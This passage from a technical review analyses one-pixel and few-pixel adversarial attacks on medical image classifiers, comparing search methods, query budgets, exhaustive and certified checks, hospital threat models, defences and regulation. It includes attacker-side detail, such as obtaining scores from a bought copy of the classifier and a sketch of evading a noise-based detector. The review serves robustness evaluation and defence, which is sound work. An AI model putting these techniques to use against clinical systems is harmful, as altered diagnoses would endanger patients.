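An attacker can avoid the problem by putting the best one-pixel solution into the first population of the three-pixel search, with two unchanged pixels added. If the program checks every candidate for a flip, the three-pixel search can't lose any flips that the one-pixel search found. Researchers who have already run the searches separately can count an image as flipped at three pixels if any smaller budget flipped it. Passing the test doesn't prove that a search is good, because a search with a 0% success rate at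 every budget also passes.

### What random tries can rule out

Random search is usually a weak attack, but its chance of missing is easy to calculate. If a share p of all permitted changes would flip an image, then N independent random tries all fail with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

| Share of changes that work | Chance that 100 tries all fail | Chance that 10,100 tries all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | almost 0 |
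| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

If 10,100 random changes all fail, the same formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one change in 3,400 works. On a 224 by 224 grey image, up to about 3,800 one-pixel changes could still succeed. A failed DE search doesn't support even this conclusion, because its later candidates depend on its earlier ones. DE is normally the better attack, but the number of queries alone isn't enough to calculate how much it missed.

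A weak search can also give a misleading ranking of networks. In the random one-pixel tests by Su and colleagues, VGG16 looked three times as robust as the All Convolutional Network, but under DE the two were almost equally vulnerable. Successful pixels may have been rarer on VGG16 and so harder to hit by chance. However, the paper gives conflicting budgets for the random search, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the search method.

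This is a practical problem because Torchattacks by default allows only about 110 queries when changing one colour pixel. On a 224 by 224 image, those queries can test at most 0.2% of the pixel positions. If 1 in 37 of the permitted changes fooled the classifier, 110 purely random tries would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

The query budget also grows more slowly than the number of pixels. The program divides the requested population (ten by default) by the number of variables, rounds down to a whole number of at least one, and multiplies the result by the number of variables. This gives nine candidates for one grey pixel, ten for one colour pixel and 15 for three colour pixels. Going from one colour pixel to three therefore triples the number of variables but raises the query limit only from 110 to 165. If a classifier "withstands the one-pixel attack" at these settings, it has withstood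 only a very short search, since the original attack could use about 370 times as many queries.

### How much a better search can find

Different searches with the same query limit can make the same network look much more or less robust. *Consensus-based optimization* allowed each method 40,000 queries per image on AlexNet. Natural evolution strategies flipped 1.7% of 1,000 photographs, a search using one candidate with random jumps flipped 5.9%, consensus-based optimisation flipped 15.0%, and DE flipped 15.4%. Someone who ran only natural evolution strategies might have concluded that more than 98% of the images were safe from one-pixel attacks.

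The differences are even larger with 50 pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts with a random set of pixels and gives each one a random extreme colour, with every red, green and blue value either 0 or 255. At each step, it swaps some of the pixels for new ones and keeps the swap only if it lowers the margin between the true class and its nearest rival. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. Unlike DE without crossover, it leaves most of a promising set in place while changing the rest.

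They compared it with other attacks on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong after the attack, including any it got wrong beforehand.

| Attack, up to 50 pixels | Sees the gradients? | Query limit | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, which finds a successful change and then shrinks it | no | 10,000 | 30.3% | 29.0% |
| PGD₀ with gradients estimated from scores | no | 10,000 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
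| CornerSearch | no | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ with true gradients | yes | not applicable | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | no | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |

The CornerSearch results come from 100 images and the others from 500. About 70% of the images survive a 50-pixel ADMM attack on VGG, but fewer than 2% survive a Sparse-RS attack of the same size. The random search also beat the white-box attack on both networks, so access to the gradients didn't guarantee a stronger test.

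Even the strongest attack in this table gives only a lower bound on how many images can be flipped. On the vision transformer XCiT, a newer gradient-based attack flipped more images than a black-box random search with the same 50 pixels. Sparse-RS's advantage may also shrink as fewer pixels are allowed. With one pixel, each swap would replace the entire attack, so the method would just try random positions in eight colours.

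Some comparisons give one attack a larger pixel budget than the other. *Pixle* (2022), which rearranges an image's existing pixels, reports 100% success on a CIFAR-10 network in 119 iterations on average, compared with 64.7% in about 5,100 iterations for DE with five pixels. But *Pixle* changed about 27 pixels per image. The result shows that the network is easy to fool with that many pixels, but it is little evidence of which search is better at finding five-pixel attacks. Morshed and colleagues list other alternatives to DE, including particle swarms, greedy choices of critical pixels and program synthesis. Any speed-up reported for these could also reflect a larger pixel budget.

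### Query curves and repeated runs

A success-against-queries curve shows the share of images flipped after each number of queries. It makes attacks with different limits comparable, because readers can compare them at any query count that both attacks reached. *Consensus-based optimization* gives the median number of queries per successful search, which is enough to work out two points on each DE curve:

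| Network | Queries by which DE had found half its flips | Images flipped by then | Images flipped at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 503 | 3.6% | 7.1% (10,000 queries) |
| VGG-16 | 386 | 5.6% | 11.1% (10,000 queries) |
| AlexNet | 785 | 7.7% | 15.4% (40,000 queries) |

On AlexNet, the remaining 39,000 or so queries only doubled the number of flipped images. On each of the three networks, a search that stopped after 110 queries, as the Torchattacks default does, would have missed more than half of the images that DE eventually flipped.

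A curve that levels off suggests that running the same search for longer would add little, but it doesn't show that the remaining images are robust. The curve can also flatten because the DE population has gathered around a mediocre pixel and stopped exploring.

Restarting the search from a new random population can find flips that an earlier run missed. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a flip on a vulnerable image, five independent runs will all miss it about 8% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 0.6% of the time. Since DE finds half its flips so early, many short runs might find more flips than one long run with the same total number of queries, although this would need testing.

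In the handwritten-digit challenge, the random search that adds squares used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries per image. Consensus-based optimisation spread the same number of queries over five runs and reduced the network's accuracy to 88.53%. Its longest run used 400,000 queries, because longer runs often turned failures into successes.

Repeating the search doesn't correct a fault that every run shares. If the fitness function favours candidates that lower the true class's score without changing the label, all ten runs may fail for the same reason. Researchers who combine runs should also report the total number of queries.

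### When it is possible to try every pixel

When an attack can change only one grey pixel, a computer can try every possibility, so there is no need to rely on a failed search. Nam and Kil (2023) did this in *AESOP* for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels and 256 grey levels, giving 200,704 combinations of position and value. Checking them all took 15 to 18 seconds per image on a machine with one graphics processor.

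Nam and Kil tested three convolutional networks, each more than 99.6% accurate. One-pixel changes could flip the classification of 2.16%, 1.02% and 0.96% of the images. These rates are exact for those images, networks and grey levels, unlike rates from a heuristic search, so no such change could flip the other 97.84% on the first network. Nam and Kil argue that heuristic searches overlook some attacks, but they didn't run DE on the same networks, so their results don't show how many attacks DE would have missed.

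They also tested whether faster, less complete searches would miss vulnerable cases. Trying only every fifth grey level still found all 414 vulnerable cases across the three networks. On the first network, trying every tenth level and skipping the outer edge found 99.1% of them in about a tenth of the time. When they also tried only every second row and column, they found just 77.3%, although their analysis of neighbouring vulnerable pixels had suggested that such a grid would find about 94.5%. One reason is that two vulnerable pixels side by side can both lie in a row that the grid skips.

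Medical images are larger, but the calculation is still manageable for X-rays and OCT scans. Alatalo and colleagues tested roughly 32,000 changes a second on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor for their brute-force maps of tissue tiles. A 224 by 224 image has about 12 times as many pixels as their 64 by 64 tiles. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a similar network would process about 2,600 of the larger images a second.

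| Changes to a 224 by 224 image | Number | Time at 32,000 a second | Time at 2,600 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour pixel, eight extreme colours | 401,408 | 13 seconds | 3 minutes |
| One grey pixel, all values | 12.8 million | 7 minutes | 82 minutes |
| One colour pixel, every fifth level of each colour | 7.1 billion | 2.6 days | 1 month |
| One colour pixel, all colours | 842 billion | 10 months | 10 years |
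| Two grey pixels, all values | 82 trillion | 82 years | 1,000 years |

Tsai and colleagues failed to flip any pneumonia X-ray to normal, but each of their one-pixel searches tried less than 0.1% of the possible changes. Trying every change could show whether the searches missed real flips or there were none to find. At the slower speed in the table, one graphics processor could do this for 100 X-rays in less than six days.

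The speed depends heavily on the software. Alatalo and colleagues altered the pixels directly on the graphics processor and classified the images in large batches. The greyscale searches by Tsai and colleagues averaged 2 minutes 49 seconds, or at most about 60 queries a second. At that rate, a complete check of one X-ray would take two and a half days.

Robustness to one-pixel attacks is harder to prove for colour images. On one of the mitosis tiles that Alatalo and colleagues mapped, none of the colours they tried had any real effect. They used every fifth level of red, green and blue, so any untested colour was within two levels of a tested one in each channel. An untested colour is very unlikely to flip the classification, especially given the MNIST result for every fifth grey level, but the search doesn't strictly prove that none would. Trying every colour on that tile would take about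 25 days. Testing every two-pixel attack is infeasible even on grey images, so ruling out such attacks requires a different method.

### Proving that no pixel works

Formal certification tries to prove that no permitted change can alter an image's label, without testing each change. One approach calculates ranges instead of single values. Suppose a network computes 2p − 3q from two pixels. If q stays at 0.5 and p can take any value from 0 to 1, the result must lie between −1.5 and 0.5. A verifier calculates such ranges through every layer. If they show that the true class's raw score always exceeds the others, no value of p can change the label.

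A verifier can check every colour of a pixel at once, so a 224 by 224 colour image would need 50,176 checks, one for each position, instead of the 842 billion queries needed to try each colour separately. Nam and Kil point to verifiers such as AI², which uses geometric shapes called zonotopes to track sets of possible inputs through a convolutional network.

The ranges that a verifier computes tend to be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. These overestimates build up from layer to layer, so a verifier can fail to certify an image that is robust. A failed proof therefore does not show that an image is vulnerable, just as a failed search does not show that it is robust. Suppose an attack flips 18 of 100 images and a verifier certifies 60. The remaining 22 are undecided, so the number of vulnerable images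 is between 18 and 40.

With larger pixel budgets, the number of combinations to check becomes a problem again, because a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. A verifier can reduce the work by letting a group of pixels vary at the same time. Certifying a group of ten covers all 45 pairs within it, but letting more pixels vary widens the ranges and makes the proof more likely to fail.

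Another approach, randomised ablation, replaces the classifier with a vote. It blanks out all but a few randomly chosen pixels, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times. A changed pixel can affect only the copies that keep it. If each copy keeps k of the d pixels, changing ρ of them can affect at most this share of the votes:

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. For one changed pixel, Δ is simply k/d. Suppose each copy of a 224 by 224 X-ray keeps 500 pixels and 55% of the copies vote for "pneumonia" in a two-class task. One changed pixel can affect at most 1% of the votes and five can affect at most 4.9%, so no five-pixel attack can remove the majority. With six pixels, Δ is 5.8% and the guarantee ends.

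In practice, the vote comes from a finite sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. It also applies to the voting system, not to the original classifier. A network given only 1% of an X-ray may miss a small nodule, so the voting system could make worse diagnoses on unaltered images. Other certified methods can have a similar drawback. *Consensus-based optimization* notes that limiting how sharply a network can respond to changes in its input often makes it less accurate on unaltered images.

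A certificate of this kind covers one image and one pixel budget, counted at the classifier's input. It guarantees that the predicted label will not change within that budget, but not that the label is correct. For example, a melanoma that the classifier misclassifies as a benign mole could still be certified as robust.

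## What would stop such an attack in a hospital?

A few-pixel attacker needs the classifier's scores for thousands of trial images and a way to replace a patient's image before the classifier processes it. The researchers had both in the published experiments. In a hospital, an attacker who lacks either one can't carry out the attack, even if the classifier is vulnerable to it.

### Getting the scores and the image

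The classifier's scores are probably easier to get. A hospital could notice or block thousands of queries by logging and limiting requests. But Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, point out that the classifier is usually part of a commercial product, so an attacker could buy it too. Searching on a private copy would leave nothing in the hospital's logs.

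The attacker's copy of the classifier would have to match the hospital's version closely, including how it resizes images, because an altered pixel that barely flips one version's prediction may not change another's. An attacker without a copy could train a similar network and hope that the altered image fools both, but Levy et al. warn that this may not work. Korpihalkola et al. and Tsai et al. searched for pixels on the same networks they attacked, so their success rates don't show how often a pixel found on one network would fool another.

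Replacing the image is harder, because hospitals store and move scans through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which is normally a closed network. Levy and colleagues argue that break-ins are realistic, since more than 500 healthcare organisations reported data breaches in 2019. However, copying an image is easier than swapping it unnoticed between the scanner and the classifier. The attacker also has to obtain the image first, because the search must run on that image. Speed is less of an obstacle. The greyscale searches by Tsai and colleagues took under three minutes on average with an ordinary gaming graphics card.

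Someone with this much access could often do more damage in simpler ways, such as swapping two patients' scans or locking the whole archive. Levy and colleagues list motives including ransom, insurance fraud, revenge and getting treated sooner, but a few-pixel attack suits few of them. In their example of fraud, a patient adds a lesion to a brain scan as evidence for a claim, and a single odd pixel would not convince a doctor who looked at the scan.

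The attack makes more sense when software decides alone and the attacker controls the image but not the result. For example, a dishonest clinic could send its own scans to an insurer's automatic checker without breaking into anything. In *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, a researcher named Wu calls the current risk of adversarial attacks relatively low, partly because people still understand these weaknesses poorly. Wu thinks the risk may grow as hospitals use more AI.

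### Signing the image

Levy and colleagues recommend securing the network and using digital signatures. To sign an image, the scanner computes a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file, and encrypts it with a private key. Before analysing the image, the classifier's computer recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Changing one pixel by one level changes the hash, so the check detects visible and invisible changes equally well. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them. Sipola and Kokkonen also mention that other researchers have proposed hash-based fingerprints as a safeguard.

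The check helps only if the receiving computer runs it and rejects images that fail. It must also run before any legitimate change, such as resizing an X-ray or cutting a slide into tiles, because these changes alter the hash too. It would not stop an attacker who can alter the image in the classifier's memory after the check, or the dishonest clinic, which could sign its own altered scans.

### How visible is the pixel?

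In the 2020 attacks on the mitosis detector, the search often chose bright yellow, which a person could easily spot in an enlarged tile. In 2021, Korpihalkola and colleagues tried to hide the pixel by adding a colour penalty to the fitness function. To hide mitosis, they minimised

0.6 × mitosis score + 0.4 × colour difference.

The colour difference is the root-mean-square gap between the new pixel and the average of its eight neighbours, with red, green and blue each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the neighbours average (0.5, 0.3, 0.5), a dull purple. Yellow, (1, 1, 0), differs from this by 0.57, and a brown of (0.4, 0.4, 0) differs by 0.30. The search would therefore select yellow over brown only if yellow lowered the mitosis score by at least 0.18 more than brown did.

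| | Plain attack, 2020 | Colour-optimised attack, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitosis tiles attacked | 5,343 | 1,771 |
| Starting colours | any | within 50 levels of the neighbours' average |
| Candidates | 200 | 1,500 |
| Most generations | 100 | 20 |
| Most queries | 20,200 | 31,500 |
| Tiles flipped | 64% | between 10% and 20% |

The researchers don't give an exact success rate for the second attack, but a tenth of the tiles ended with scores of about 0.12 or less and a fifth with 0.67 or less, so the share below 0.5 is between a tenth and a fifth. The median score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. Brown pixels worked best, with red and green values around 100 and blue near zero.

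Blending clearly reduced the success rate, but the colour penalty may not be the main reason. On a tile that starts at 0.98, a flip improves the first part of the fitness by at least 0.29, while pure yellow in the example adds only 0.23 to the second part. A conspicuous pixel that flipped the label should therefore have had better fitness than one that blended in but had no effect. The search may have tried too few bright colours, because it started close to the surrounding colours and ran for only 20 generations. If so, a longer search might recover some of the lost flips, though with more visible pixels.

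The group chose the weights by judging which pixels looked least noticeable, and did not report testing whether pathologists could spot them. Even a yellow pixel may go unnoticed, because a slide contains thousands of tiles and a pathologist has little reason to enlarge one that the software classifies as normal.

### Can software detect the pixel?

In *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022) built a detector for yellow-pixel attacks. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Theirs compresses the 12,288 numbers in a tissue tile to 500. They trained it only on ordinary tiles, so it learned to rebuild tissue but not stray yellow pixels. A large difference between a tile and its reconstruction therefore suggests tampering.

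How the detector adds up the gaps matters a great deal, because one pixel is such a small part of a tile. Alatalo and colleagues used the Minkowski distance,

(Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are matching values in the tile and its reconstruction. With p = 2 this is the ordinary straight-line distance. They chose p = 7, which gives large gaps far more weight. Suppose every value is normally off by 0.02, and an attack makes the three values of one pixel off by 0.5. With p = 2 the distance rises by only 7%, from 2.22 to 2.38, but with p = 7 it rises more than sevenfold, from 0.077 to 0.585.

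The detector flagged 7,993 of 8,484 attacked tiles (94%), including all 322 that had flipped the classifier's label. The 491 it missed were all failed attacks. This is a strong result against that attack, but with only 322 successful attacks to test on, the true miss rate for them could still plausibly be around 1%.

Alatalo and colleagues give an example of a false alarm but not the false-alarm rate, which a hospital would need to know. They also tested only the plain attack, not the colour-optimised one. If the hidden pixel in the example were off by 0.1 instead of 0.5, the distance with p = 7 would rise only from 0.077 to about 0.118, which could easily pass for normal variation.

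*An approach to detecting L0 optimized attacks on image processing neural networks* proposes a statistical test of the image itself, which would not have to be rebuilt for each classifier or type of image. This would be convenient for a hospital that uses many classifiers, if the test worked on medical images.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) describe a newer detector for radiology in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. It adds faint random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's score changes. An unusually large change suggests an attack, because the noise has disrupted a carefully tuned pattern. They tested the detector with three networks, including a vision transformer, on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. It caught 94.8% of attacked images on average, with false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones.

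All four of their attacks could change the whole image slightly, and none was limited to a few pixels. Such attacks suit this method because noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 can drown out changes of 0.01. The same noise would barely affect a pixel that had changed by 0.5. The researchers acknowledge a similar weakness against attacks that add a visible patch. However, a one-pixel attack that stops just past the decision boundary might be fragile enough for noise elsewhere in the image to undo it. Running the detector on existing one-pixel examples would show whether it can catch them.

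Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 has been altered. The detector would probably catch it but would also flag about 300 untouched X-rays, so staff would soon ignore the warnings. A single tissue slide divided into 10,000 tiles would also produce about 300 false alarms.

### Can software remove the pixel?

Tsai and colleagues suggest denoising, resizing or blurring images before classifying them, but they did not test these defences.

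A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3-by-3 block around it. Suppose the grey values in a block are 90, 92, 95, 97, 100, 101, 103, 104 and 108, with a median of 100. If an attacker changes the 100 to 255, the median rises only to 101, so the filter removes almost all of the attacker's change.

A 3-by-3 median filter that removes altered pixels also removes small real findings. A bright spot 2 pixels wide and 2 high fills at most four of the nine positions in a block, so on an even background the filter erases it completely. A 3-by-3 spot loses only its corners. When software shrinks a 1,024-pixel-wide X-ray to 224 pixels, a finding 9 pixels wide becomes about 2 pixels wide, so filtering after shrinking could erase it. On some images, such as mammograms, tiny bright specks can be the first sign of cancer.

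The filter is also weaker at sharp edges. If five pixels in a block have a value of 60 and the other four have a value of 200, the median is 60. Changing one dark pixel to white makes the median 200. A search that tests its changes on filtered images would therefore tend to find pixels along edges, where one change can still have a large effect.

Resizing an image by averaging neighboring pixels dilutes an altered pixel, but it dilutes a real one-pixel finding just as much, and it doesn't help if the attacker alters the image after resizing. JPEG compression represents each 8-by-8 pixel block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and usually rounds the fine ones more heavily. An isolated pixel contributes to both kinds of pattern, so compression tends to weaken and smear it without removing it entirely, and it has a similar effect on a small real spot.

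A filter could instead replace only pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, which would leave most of the image unchanged. It would still remove real isolated specks, and it would miss an altered pixel that resembles its neighbours. To judge any of these defences, a hospital would need to know how many flips it prevents and how many small lesions the classifier then misses, which image quality alone would not show.

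### Training against the attack

In a 2020 study of lung nodules, Paul and colleagues tried to make the classifier itself more resistant to attack. They attacked three convolutional networks that predict whether a nodule is malignant, using one-pixel attacks and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel slightly in a single step.

| Accuracy | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
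|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.1% | 75.5% | 76% |
| One-pixel attack | 72.15% | 73% | 73% |
| FGSM | 46.4% | 39.24% | 39.71% |

One defense added attacked images to the training set and combined several networks, each trained from a different random start. It correctly classified 81.43% of images after one-pixel attacks and 82.27% after FGSM attacks.

Both figures are higher than the original networks' accuracy without any attack, so the defence must have done more than restore lost accuracy. Combining networks often improves accuracy on unaltered images too. The study's abstract does not give the combined system's accuracy on those images, so it is unclear how much of the gain is resistance to attack. The one-pixel attack had also done little damage for the defence to prevent.

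A patent on the same defence, *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems* (Paul, Goldgof and colleagues, 2023), describes a system that combines the networks' separate probabilities into one before choosing a label. Suppose three networks each give a nodule a 0.70 probability of being malignant, and an attacker finds a pixel change that lowers the first to 0.30. If the other two only fall to 0.68 and 0.69, the average is still 0.56 and the label stays the same.

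In this example, the attacker searched on only one of the networks. An attacker who could query the whole system would see the average and search for a pixel that lowered it. Such pixels may be rarer, since they have to affect several networks at once, but the search would not need to change.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Levy and colleagues showed that testing a defence only against attackers who ignore it can be misleading. They rebuilt five published defences for medical images, repeated the original attacks, and then designed new attacks tailored to each defence. The table shows the three defences that failed most completely.

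| Defence | Images | Accuracy without attack | Original attack | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined networks, as in Paul and colleagues | lung CT slices | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in denoiser | chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Detector of unusual activity inside the network | chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |

Researchers defeated the combined networks by working out a separate attack on each one and averaging the results. They fooled the denoiser without access to its weights by training their own networks with the same design and attacking those.

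All of these attacks used gradients and could change the whole image. They show that a defence can look strong and then fail completely, but they do not show how well any of the five would resist a few-pixel attack. When Levy and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble, they also used different networks and images from Paul and colleagues, so the 0% does not apply directly to the original system.

Defences that make gradients hard to compute offer little protection against differential evolution, which never uses them. If the hospital's system filters each image before returning a score, the search favours pixel changes that still work after filtering, even if the attacker doesn't know the filter exists. A separate detector is harder to evade because its output is not part of the score. An attacker would have to obtain a copy of the detector or learn from refused images, then add its output to the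 fitness function, as Korpihalkola and colleagues did with colour.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that an attack designed to evade their detector is impossible to craft, but they did not try to build one. An obvious approach would be to score each candidate on several noisy copies of the image and keep only pixels that work on most of them. This would multiply the number of queries, and only a test could show whether it works.

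A fair test of any defence would run the few-pixel search against the complete system, include the detector's output in the fitness function, and allow enough queries that a failed search is evidence the defence works. It would also report how the defence affects unaltered images, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting every image.

### What doctors would notice

The chest doctor whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed thought that one altered image would rarely change a patient's treatment. Doctors usually look at several images of a patient, taken from different angles, and consider the medical history. A doctor who still suspects a disease can call the patient back. An attacker would have to fool the classifier on several images and hope that nothing else pointed to the disease.

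This is one doctor's opinion about one kind of care, but the reasoning is sound wherever a doctor reads the images. It is weaker where a hospital uses software to decide which scans a doctor sees. A scan that the classifier wrongly calls normal might get only a brief look or none, which makes the disease-to-normal errors that worried this doctor even more serious. Checking a random sample of the "normal" results would catch some of these errors, though it would probably miss a single attack on one patient.

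Tissue slides have a different safeguard, because pathologists judge how fast a tumour is growing from the number of dividing cells, not from a single tile. If a detector found 20 dividing cells on a slide, each in its own tile, hiding one would still leave 19. Someone who attacked all 20 tiles with the 2020 attack's 64% success rate would hide about 13 cells, which could change the assessment. That would take about 13 altered pixels and, at an average of about 9,000 queries per tile, about 180,000 queries.

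### Accidental faults

Tsai and colleagues argue that one-pixel errors could also happen by accident, through a faulty instrument or a processing mistake. An accidental error could have the same effect on a classifier as an attack, but the risk is very different because the altered pixel isn't chosen to do the most harm.

In the earlier tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, 33% of attacks on the ResNet succeeded, and 3.1% of those successful changes still worked at a random position. This suggests that a strong change in a random place would flip about 1% of the images. The rate for a real fault in a large scan is probably lower, because these photographs are tiny and the colours came from successful attacks. However, blacking out single pixels did flip some breast ultrasound images.

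A broken sensor element can affect the same position in every image a machine takes, so even if it rarely changes the classifier's result, it could cause many wrong results over months. It would be easier to find than an attack, because the same pixel would look wrong in scan after scan. Routine equipment tests can catch it, and software can then fill in the faulty pixel from its neighbours. A simple filter may be enough, because no attacker is choosing a pixel at an edge to evade it. Digital signatures would not help, because the scanner would sign the faulty image as genuine.

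### What the rules require

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has since March 2023 required manufacturers submitting new applications for internet-connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses, and to list the software components in each device. It does not mention adversarial images. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers altered inputs that cause wrong classifications, under the name "model evasion", but such guidance is not legally binding.

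In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires manufacturers to manage information security risks, including unauthorised access. Article 15 of the AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. But under a 2026 amendment, these duties will not apply to AI in such devices until August 2, 2028.

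None of these rules sets a pixel budget, a query limit or a maximum success rate for attacks. Morshed and colleagues propose a framework specifically for one-pixel attacks that includes robustness tests and incident disclosure. Until regulators or standards bodies adopt something similar, a manufacturer could test only against faint changes to the whole image, without checking whether one bright pixel changes the diagnosis.
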